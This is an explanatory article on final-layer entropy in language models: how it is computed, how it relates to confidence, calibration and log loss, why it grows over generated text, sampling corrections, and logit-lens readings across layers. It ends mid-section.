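# Final-layer entropy in language models and what it says about confidence and calibration

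## What final-layer entropy is and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it then picks one. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into information theory in 1948, measures how widely the probability is spread. Final-layer entropy is the entropy of the distribution that the model's last layer produces, from which the next token is picked. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, as after "The capital of France is", and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens, as after "My favourite colour is".

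Researchers use final-layer entropy as an indicator of confidence to flag probable errors, weight training examples and study how a network arrives at its predictions. It is easy to compute because it requires only a single run of the model and no knowledge of the right answer. Because it is computed without the right answer, it cannot show by itself whether the model is right.

### From the last vector to a distribution

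Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model represents each token in the text as a vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding (the vector the model starts with) plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

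To predict the next token, the model takes the residual-stream vector at the last position in the text, after the last layer has added its output, and converts it into probabilities in three operations. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes these operations in order.

The final normalisation rescales the vector. In the version known as LayerNorm, the formula is

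LN(x) = γ × (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

where m and v are the mean and the variance of the numbers in x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are vectors of parameters that the model learned in training. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean. In both versions the length of the incoming vector almost drops out: doubling every number in x leaves the result nearly unchanged.

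The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model then multiplies each row by the normalised vector to get that token's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use widely, this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257.

The softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

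The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The resulting probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit has no effect. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

Before the softmax, one can divide all the logits by a positive constant T, called the temperature. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) writes this as z → z/T. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, one below 1 sharpens it, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the top token stays the same.

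### The formula and a worked example

The Shannon entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

with the sum running over all the tokens. The term −ln p_i is large for improbable tokens and zero for a certain one, so H is the average of that "surprise", weighted by the model's own probabilities. It reaches its minimum of 0 when one token has all the probability, and its maximum of ln N when N tokens have equal shares. As Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, point out, shuffling the tokens leaves the value unchanged. This is convenient, since a vocabulary has no natural order, but it also means that a distribution with 99% on "Paris" has the same entropy as one with 99% on "Lyon" if the rest of the probability lies in the same proportions.

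Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.271 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.344 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.217 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | 0.832 |

The entropy is 0.83 nats using natural logarithms, or 1.20 bits using base-2 logarithms, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. Dividing the entropy in nats by the maximum for three tokens, ln 3 or about 1.10 nats, gives a normalised entropy of 0.76, where 0 means certainty and 1 means all three tokens are equally likely.

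### Two senses of "residual"

People often call final-layer entropy the "residual entropy", meaning the entropy that remains after the last layer. The word "residual" also appears in "residual stream", the vector to which the layers add. Final-layer entropy is the one that bears on a model's confidence, but people also compute entropies of the residual stream, and the two are easy to confuse because the results look similar on a plot.

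Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a measure called matrix-based entropy. They stack the hidden vectors of many tokens into a matrix Z, compute K = ZZᵀ, and divide each eigenvalue of K by the sum of all of them. The results add up to 1, so the Shannon formula applies to them as it does to probabilities. The entropy is low when the vectors lie along a few directions and high when they spread over many. The calculation doesn't use the vocabulary or the unembedding matrix. With a single token, K has only one eigenvalue, so the matrix-based entropy is zero however flat the next-token distribution is.

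*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) plots this measure layer by layer and finds a peak around layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at layer 28 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The measure differs from output entropy, so these peaks do not show that the two models become least certain in their late layers.

Attention entropy, by contrast, measures how widely a layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), attention entropy rose during generation in every model, while output entropy fell in some models and rose in others.

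### What an entropy figure has to state

An entropy of 0.83 means little on its own. The simplest missing detail is the unit, which depends on the base of the logarithm and varies between papers. The code that Ali and colleagues publish uses natural logarithms, whereas *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) uses base 2. A cut-off such as 0.5 therefore means a different degree of spread in each.

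Temperature matters just as much. Ali and colleagues apply the softmax to the unscaled logits, but *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) includes the decoding temperature in the softmax when it defines token entropy. For the same model output, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.44 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2.

Entropy also depends on which tokens the sum covers. The maximum is ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats, over GPT-2's whole vocabulary, and ln 4, about 1.39 nats, over the four options of a multiple-choice question. An entropy of 0.83 nats is thus 0.08 of the maximum in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Multiple-choice tests often use only the options. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions with four choices each, Ali and colleagues take the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer. Rescaling those four probabilities to add up to 1 can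 hide how much probability the model assigns to other tokens. For example, if a model assigns 0.19 to B, 0.01 to the other three letters together, and 0.80 to tokens that are not answer letters, rescaling raises B to 0.95 and makes the distribution look very sharp.

Commercial APIs seldom return probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek expose only the 20 most probable tokens, and it adds an artificial "other" token to hold the remaining probability. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, instead rescale the top 20 probabilities to sum to 1. They found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, and conclude that entropy over 20 tokens closely approximates entropy over the whole vocabulary.

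That seems right for the upper end of the range and a little too generous for the lower end. *Learned Hallucination Detection* gives a way to bound the missing part by assuming that the leftover probability is spread evenly over the remaining tokens. If 5% is left over and the sampling software allows 50 tokens, the 30 unseen ones contribute at most 0.32 nats. If the software allows GPT-2's whole vocabulary, the bound rises to 0.69 nats, but with only 0.3% left over it falls to 0.05 nats. The true loss is smaller than these bounds because real leftover probability is not spread evenly. Still, a truncated figure is more trustworthy for sharp distributions than for flat ones.

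*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also computes entropy over the top 20 tokens and divides it by ln 20, about 3.0. Its normalised values are therefore on a different scale from entropies divided by the logarithm of the full vocabulary size.

Each entropy value describes one position in one text. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* reports that a DeepSeek model's output entropy averaged 0.528 early in its answers and 0.002 late in them, so a single mean over the whole answer would describe neither part. Averages can still be useful. Ali and colleagues average over 32 generated tokens because values at single positions vary too much to characterise a model. Readers therefore need to know whether a figure is an average or the value at one position.

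Average entropy is also hard to compare between models. *Video Reasoning without Training* (2025) cautions against directly comparing entropy levels across models with different training and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If a tokenizer cuts a long surname into four pieces, the model may be uncertain about the first piece and nearly certain about the other three, which lowers the average even if the model is no better at predicting which name comes next.

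### Confidence and calibration

Confidence usually means the probability that a model gives to its top token or chosen answer, which is 0.665 in the worked example. Some authors, including Stolfo and colleagues, instead measure confidence by the entropy of the output. Higher confidence usually comes with lower entropy, but neither determines the other. With the top token at 0.665, the entropy is 0.64 nats if one other token has the remaining 0.335, and 2.95 nats if that 0.335 is spread evenly over a thousand other tokens.

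Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8. If the model is calibrated, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of confidence. No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

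A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap from the diagonal may come from only a few predictions.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and takes account of bin size:

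ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin, |B_m| the number of predictions in it, n the total number of predictions, and acc and conf the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. One bin holds 60 answers with average confidence 0.90, of which 48 are right (0.80). The other holds 40 answers with average confidence 0.60, of which 26 are right (0.65). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

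In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) apply the same definitions to language models. They use only multiple-choice questions, partly because it is often unclear what would make a single token correct in free text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense, comparing a model's entropy with its log loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next.

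A sharp distribution, a correct answer and a calibrated model are different things, though discussions of entropy can easily confuse them. Sharpness is a property of a single distribution and can be computed from the logits. Checking whether an answer is correct requires an answer key. Calibration also requires a key, but it is measured over many answers, because a single prediction made at 0.8 is either right or wrong and can't show whether such predictions are right 80% of the time.

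A model's entropy can be low even when it assigns low probability to the token actually in the text. Diao and colleagues found a prominent cluster of such tokens in text used for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and called them "confident conflicts". In their example, the model predicts "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron". "Ball" is a reasonable prediction there, so not every confident conflict is an error by the model, but the mismatch can't be detected from the low entropy alone.

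A model can be calibrated but useless. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four options, picks one at random and is right a quarter of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and a normalised entropy of 1.

Accuracy and calibration can also change independently across the layers of a single network. Joshi and colleagues read predictions from the intermediate layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to earlier layers. Accuracy on MMLU questions levelled off by about layer 26, but the expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell towards the output.

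## How much entropy should remain, judged by log loss

The right amount of final-layer entropy depends on the position in the text. An entropy of 0.6 nats is too high after "The capital of France is" and probably too low after "My favourite colour is". Log loss, which pretraining minimises, gives a way to judge how much entropy should remain. At each position it equals −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 nats if it gave 0.05.

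### Splitting the loss into two parts

Suppose that after a certain context people write token i with probability p_i, while the model gives it probability q_i. (From here on, p stands for the text's probabilities and q for the model's.) Over many such occasions, the model's average log loss is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i

Adding and subtracting Σ p_i ln p_i splits this into two terms:

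H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text. It depends only on how people write, so no change to the model can reduce it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1. This means that the sum Σ p_i ln(q_i / p_i), which equals −KL(p‖q), is at most Σ (q_i − p_i), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q_i = p_i for every token.

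Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text, p, and the model's entropy then equals H(p). A perfect model therefore keeps some entropy wherever the text has several possible continuations. Training that lowers the loss pushes entropy towards zero only where people almost always write the same thing.

The table shows results, in nats, for five models at a position where people write one token 70% of the time and a different one 30% of the time.

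| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Log loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 60/40 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 30/70 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The 70/30 model's average loss of 0.61 is the lowest possible here. The 95/5 model has a slightly lower loss when the first token comes (0.05 instead of 0.36) but a much higher loss when the second one does (3.0 instead of 1.2), so its average loss is 0.93.

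A model's entropy is the average loss it would have if its own probabilities were the true ones. The 95/5 model has an entropy of 0.20 but a loss of 0.93, so it is overconfident. The 60/40 model has an entropy slightly above its loss, so it is underconfident.

The 50/50 model's entropy and loss are both 0.69, but it contains less information than the 70/30 model because it doesn't show which token is more likely. This shows up only in its higher loss. The 30/70 model has the same entropy as the text but swaps the two tokens' probabilities, so comparing a model's entropy with the text's isn't enough either.

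If there are only two possible tokens, and the first has true probability p and predicted probability q, then entropy minus loss equals (q − p) × ln((1 − q)/q). This is zero only when q = p or q = 0.5. So a match between entropy and loss rules out every wrong prediction except an even split between the two tokens.

The remaining entropy also affects what kind of text a model produces. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is over 53%. Similarly, people would hardly ever write a text in which every token is the most probable one.

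### Uncertainty in the text and in the model

For real text, nobody knows p. Researchers can measure a model's loss but can't directly see how much of it is H(p) and how much is KL divergence, because a long context almost never occurs twice.

The two sources are usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the text, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has failed to learn. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the example of Vänern, a lake in Sweden. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks a fact. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, and more training would not change that.

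The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that per-token entropy cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty by itself. For example, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have learned the answer to a question and still spread its probability over several equally correct phrasings.

The decomposition applies to the loss and not to the model's entropy, so subtracting the text's entropy from the model's doesn't isolate the epistemic part. A model that has learned something false may have very little entropy. In the 70/30 example, the 60/40 model's error raised its entropy above the text's, while the 95/5 model's much larger error lowered it below the text's.

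Since p is unknown, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a proxy for it. A larger model of the same family normally has a lower loss on the same text, and since H(p) is the same for both, the improvement must come from the KL term. Where a small model was uncertain and the large one nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. Where both were uncertain, they called it "aleatoric-like". They paired LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 30B and 65B, and Pythia 1.4B with Pythia 12B. For LLaMA they used Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended, since a large model that had memorised an article would be certain for the wrong reason. The tokens on which only the small model was uncertain tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms.

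They then looked for the same distinction inside the small model. They took tokens for which its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to predict whether the large model's entropy was close to zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The probe reached 0.94 for LLaMA 7B against 30B, 0.93 against 65B and 0.87 for the Pythia pair, while the best cut-off on the small model's own entropy did little better than chance.

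This suggests that the internal vectors contain information about the source of the uncertainty that entropy doesn't capture. A LLaMA probe trained only on Wikipedia also scored 0.82 on code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia. The Pythia probe transferred less well, and its score fell to 0.67 on code.

The test was easier than practical use would be because it left out the tokens for which the large model's entropy lay between the two groups. When the researchers included them, accuracy for the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair dropped from about 85% to about 75%.

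In the same study, the researchers also tried a method that needs no larger model at prediction time. They gave the model the prompt and one candidate next token, then a new-document marker, then the prompt again. They expected the model to copy the candidate when it lacked a fact, which would lower its entropy, and to copy it less when the sentence was open-ended. For LLaMA 7B against 30B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for plain entropy. It reached only 0.61 for LLaMA 30B against 65B, and it failed on Pythia, with values around 0.54.

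Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect because the large models also lack many facts. When both models are uncertain about an obscure date, the method counts the date as open-ended text. "Aleatoric" in this study therefore means something closer to "not resolved by a model about four to nine times as large".

Later work has looked for estimates that don't depend on a larger model. One standard approach compares many versions of a model that all fit the training data. If the versions agree on a 70/30 split between two tokens, the uncertainty comes from the text, but if each puts nearly all its probability on a different token, it comes from the model. The mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters measures this disagreement. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that estimating it is intractable for models of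 this size and uses a variance-based approximation instead.

*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) compares token-level estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with entropy and loss on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The epistemic estimates correlated more strongly with loss than with entropy, and the reverse was true of the aleatoric estimates. This fits the decomposition, in which a model's error raises its loss but can raise or lower its entropy. These are only correlations, and they do not make a single token's entropy a measure of either kind of uncertainty.

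*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) argues that dividing uncertainty into two categories is too crude for language models, because it doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the input or from poorly learned representations. It proposes tracing uncertainty to specific parts of the generation process. The objection seems fair when the goal is to repair a model, but the two-part division is still the relevant one for judging how much entropy should remain, since only the KL part of the loss can shrink.

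### Entropy calibration

Although nobody can measure H(p) directly, a model's entropy and its log loss are both measurable, and one can ask whether they agree. This is the idea of entropy calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* defines a model as entropy calibrated if

H(q) = L(p‖q)

where H(q) is the average of −ln q over text that the model itself generates, and L(p‖q) is the average of −ln q over text that people wrote in response to the same prompts. The calibration error is the difference between the two. At a temperature of 1, H(q) per token is the same thing as final-layer entropy averaged along the model's own text.

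The definition of entropy calibration follows from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy at every level of confidence. Replacing accuracy with log loss and confidence with entropy gives the condition that whenever the entropy is h, the average loss should also be h. Entropy calibration as usually defined is less strict and compares only the overall averages of entropy and loss. Unlike expected calibration error, it needs no answer key, but errors can cancel, so a model with too little entropy on names and too much on verbs could pass.

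In the same study, researchers had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B continue Wikipedia articles and sorted the results by average entropy. Among the samples with the lowest entropy, one at 0.07 nats was an article on an episode of *The Office*, and one at 0.55 nats was a numbered list of storms. The researchers describe such text as either repetitive or copied from the training data. Text at about 2.5 nats read well, and text between 4.9 and 7.6 nats was incoherent. An automatic measure of text quality was also lower at both ends of the range. For this kind of writing, an average well under 1 nat is a sign of trouble, even though low entropy at a single position is often right.

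### Why entropy grows over a generated text

In training, a model always predicts the next token of human-written text, but when it generates, it continues its own earlier tokens. A slightly odd token makes the context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and so on.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, worked out how far this could go. Let ε be the model's average KL divergence per token, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. Their bound on the gap between loss and entropy per token is

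|loss − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity can differ between two distributions. The limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence between them, and the divergence over a whole text is about T times the divergence per token. Here the quantity is −ln q for the whole text. To keep it finite, the proof first mixes a very small share of uniformly random text into the model, which produces the term with ln(1/ε).

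With GPT-2's vocabulary and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 1.6 nats for a text of 100 tokens and 4.8 nats for 1,000 tokens. With an ε of 0.01, it is above 15 nats at 100 tokens, which is more than the maximum possible entropy of 10.8 nats, so it rules nothing out. The bound describes the worst case and can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave.

The worst case is possible, however. Braverman and colleagues imagine a model that imitates human text perfectly, except that at each step it has a probability of 1/T of switching permanently to random words. For T = 1,000, this adds about 0.001 nats per token to its loss on human text, which would be very hard to notice. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, on average about 37% of them come after the switch. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and random words have 10.8, the average entropy rises to almost 6 nats.

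They also measured real models. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 when it was 700 tokens into its own text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss or entropy in nats, or roughly the number of plausible next words, so this was an increase from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. The researchers used New York Times articles as the human text because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-2's training or validation data. In three other models of the time, two of which were LSTMs (an older type of network), the increase was between 0.2 and 0.5 nats.

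These are results for models from 2019 and earlier, and one might expect better models to have left the problem behind. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. The theory uses a very simple model that stores how often it saw each token in training. It generates normally until it happens to produce a token it saw only once, and from then on its entropy is higher by a constant C. If the chance of producing such a token is r at each step and r is small, the expected entropy at step t is about

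H_t ≈ H_0 + r × t × C

so entropy grows in a straight line, and the total excess over a text grows with roughly the square of its length.

How fast r shrinks with more training data depends on how common rare tokens are. In human language, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i^a, with a close to 1. A classic result in statistics then implies that r is proportional to m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For a = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as much data cuts r to less than half. For a = 1.1 it is −0.09, and the same increase cuts r by only a fifth. With more data, the model learns many tokens that used to be rare, but the data also contains new ones that appear only once. Real models don't work by counting words, so the researchers have to assume that ideas and facts in text are as unevenly distributed as words.

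They tested this on four families of base models (models without post-training), from Pythia 410M to Qwen2.5-72B. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, with up to 1,024 tokens each. On human text, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. The entropy of the generated text started near that loss and kept rising.

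Larger models were hardly better on prose. The table shows the scaling exponents. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference, and −1 would mean that a model ten times larger has a tenth of the error.

| Text | Power-law exponent a | Predicted scaling | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
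| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the calibration error to a tenth would take 10^10 times as much data. The formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, which is possible only if a is above 1, so we can conclude only "about zero" from its positive prediction for Wikipedia, not that larger models get worse.

The growth of entropy is better supported than the explanation for it. Entropy grew in every family and on every dataset. The link to rare tokens rests on three datasets, two of which have nearly the same exponent, and code differs from prose in other ways, such as having strict syntax. The researchers call for tests on more datasets. They suspect that newer families do better because of changes in training data, such as a late stage of training on less varied, higher-quality text. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the training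 details are public for only one of the four families, Pythia.

### Why truncated sampling costs log loss

Despite these results, language models rarely produce gibberish in everyday use, partly because people seldom sample from the model's full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling drops tokens that are much less probable than the top one. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 also shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, but it doesn't remove any token completely.

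All these methods lower entropy in two ways. They narrow each distribution, and they make the model less likely to produce an odd token and then have to continue from it. The second effect keeps entropy lower throughout the rest of the text.

Sharpening a perfect model's distribution raises its loss on human text, because people sometimes write the improbable token. The perfect 70/30 model has an entropy and a loss of 0.61 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, its probabilities become 84/16, its entropy falls to 0.43 and its loss rises to 0.68. With top-p sampling at 0.6, only the first token remains. The entropy is then zero and the loss is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to a token that people write 30% of the time.

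Much the same problem arises with an imperfect model. Training has already adjusted its probabilities to minimise the loss on human text, so making every distribution sharper can do little to improve the loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* tested temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and found that lower temperatures reduced entropy and increased log loss. At some temperature the two were equal, but the loss was higher than the model's original loss. That temperature was similar for small and large models, as one would expect if they accumulate error at a similar rate.

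The study treats log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since a model can have low loss only if it gives reasonable probability to most of what people write. Someone who wants one coherent answer may not mind losing some diversity. Diversity matters more when people sample many answers to a difficult problem and combine them, or use a model to generate training data.

### Correcting entropy without raising the loss

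In theory, lowering a model's entropy doesn't have to increase its loss. The argument, which goes back to Braverman and colleagues, starts with a quantity f that we can compute for any text. We multiply the model's probability for each text by exp(αf), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and choose the α that gives the lowest loss on human text. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best α can't make the loss worse. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero. The slope is proportional to the average of f in the adjusted model's text minus its average in human text, so the two averages must be equal.

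If f is −ln q for the whole text, the adjusted model is entropy calibrated. This amounts to applying a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens, so a token loses probability if it tends to lead to incoherent text later, even if it fits the text so far. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens alone.

Braverman and colleagues therefore also proposed a version that needs less computation, in which f is the entropy of the model's next prediction after each candidate token. On a small LSTM, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. But it looks only one step ahead, and it guarantees a match only for that one-step entropy on human-written contexts.

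*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* proves that one can get close to full calibration in a feasible number of steps (one that grows as a polynomial), without raising the loss. The method replaces the probability q(v) of each candidate token v with a value proportional to

q(v)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × F(v))

where F(v) is the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model picks v. When α is positive, tokens that lead to high-entropy text become less likely. The procedure works backwards from the last position, choosing an α for each one.

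Computing F exactly is infeasible, so the proof assumes that there is an efficient way to train a predictor of F whose average error on new examples is at most δ. Under this assumption, the calibration error per token is at most about 2δ, plus a small amount for imperfect choices of α. The assumption is plausible, since the predictor only has to turn a text into one number and neural networks are good at such tasks. But the predictor has to be accurate after every candidate token, including ones that people would never write there, and nobody has shown how accurate it can be in practice.

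The method also requires too much computation to be practical. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, each trained on repeatedly sampled continuations. For GPT-2's vocabulary and a text of 1,000 tokens, that means about 50 million predictors. The proof shows that the trade-off between entropy and loss can be avoided in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical replacement for top-p sampling.

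Ahmed and Singh's decoding method, EPIC, comes closer to that. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(−α × H), where H is the model's entropy over the next k tokens if it picks that token (k is 4 in their calibration test). They choose α to minimise log loss on held-out text or on text from a larger model. By the same argument as before, this choice can't raise the loss on that text, and it makes the average lookahead entropy match the text's. If a larger model wrote the text, the match is with that model and not with human writing.

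Computing the future entropy of every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. EPIC adds random noise to the logits so that picking the highest result is equivalent to sampling. It then uses upper and lower limits on H to rule out tokens that can't have the highest result, and computes H only for the rest. Ahmed and Singh calculate that, with typical values, about four such computations per token are enough.

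They describe the method as avoiding both repetitive text with too little entropy and gibberish with too much. The formula does only one of these at a time, because a positive α always favors lower future entropy and a negative α always favors higher. Since α is fixed for each kind of task, the method corrects a model's average tendency but has no target entropy for correcting individual texts in either direction.

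In their experiments, the entropy of text produced with EPIC closely followed the reference log loss, while the entropy of text from top-k, top-p and min-p sampling consistently deviated from it. To judge writing quality, they had a GPT-5 model compare each method's output with min-p's. EPIC won 58% of the comparisons on stories, ahead of top-k with 54%, and 56% on news summaries, ahead of top-p with 52%. Its stories were also more varied than those of the other methods that produced coherent text. These are modest gains. The temperature baseline won 0% and 2%, but it used a temperature of 1.5, which produced mostly gibberish, so it is weak evidence about temperature sampling at normal settings.

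On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, EPIC solved 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for always choosing the top token and 75.6% for the best of the other sampling methods. The researchers used a random subset of the problems, and every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/82, which suggests that the subset had 82 problems. In that case EPIC solved 70 and the top-token method 65, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calibration result is therefore better supported than the claim that matching entropy improves reasoning.

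## How entropy changes through the layers and where different models end

A model's final distribution forms over many layers, and researchers usually track its entropy along the way with the logit lens, which gives a next-token distribution, and therefore an entropy, for every layer. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*.

### How the logit lens works

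The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. To see what it predicts after layer 12, one takes the residual-stream vector at that point and puts it through the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax, as if it had come from layer 48. *FlexModel* (2023) writes the first two steps as

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W_U

where h is the vector after the chosen layer and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Repeating this at every layer and computing the entropy each time gives the model's entropy profile.

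At the last layer, the reading is exact because the lens performs the same calculation as the model. *QLENS* (2025) describes the lens as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, so readings at earlier layers are hypothetical. The reading at layer 12, for example, shows what GPT-2 would predict if layers 13 to 48 added nothing. GPT-2 was not trained to produce a readable prediction at that layer.

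The readings often still make sense. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text breaks off at "an aut", and the lens shows "oreceptor" as the top prediction before "oregressive" replaces it in later layers. In most of the examples, GPT-2's final prediction was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers. In another text, which obviously repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low until the very last layers.

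The lens can read early vectors if the layers share a coordinate system. According to the post, each layer only adds to the residual stream, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both make a shared coordinate system more likely but don't guarantee it. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, account for the rotation in the next one and produce exactly the same output, while the lens showed nonsense. A reading therefore depends on how a model stores information as well as on what it has computed.

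These errors can make the entropy too high or too low. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an early layer whose vector holds information about the token's position in directions that don't affect the unembedding matrix's output. The logits are then nearly equal, so the entropy is close to its maximum, 10.8 nats for GPT-2, whatever else the vector contains. Before GPT-2's first layer, the entropy is close to zero even though the model hasn't begun to predict anything. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so the lens gives nearly all the probability to the current input token.

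### What the tuned lens corrects

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Nora Belrose and colleagues, 2023) measures these errors. The logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, with a bias of around 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) for most layers. Belrose and colleagues also found that the covariance between the vector's components drifts from layer to layer, often changing sharply at the last one. An unembedding matrix fitted to the last layer can therefore decode the earlier ones inaccurately.

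Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

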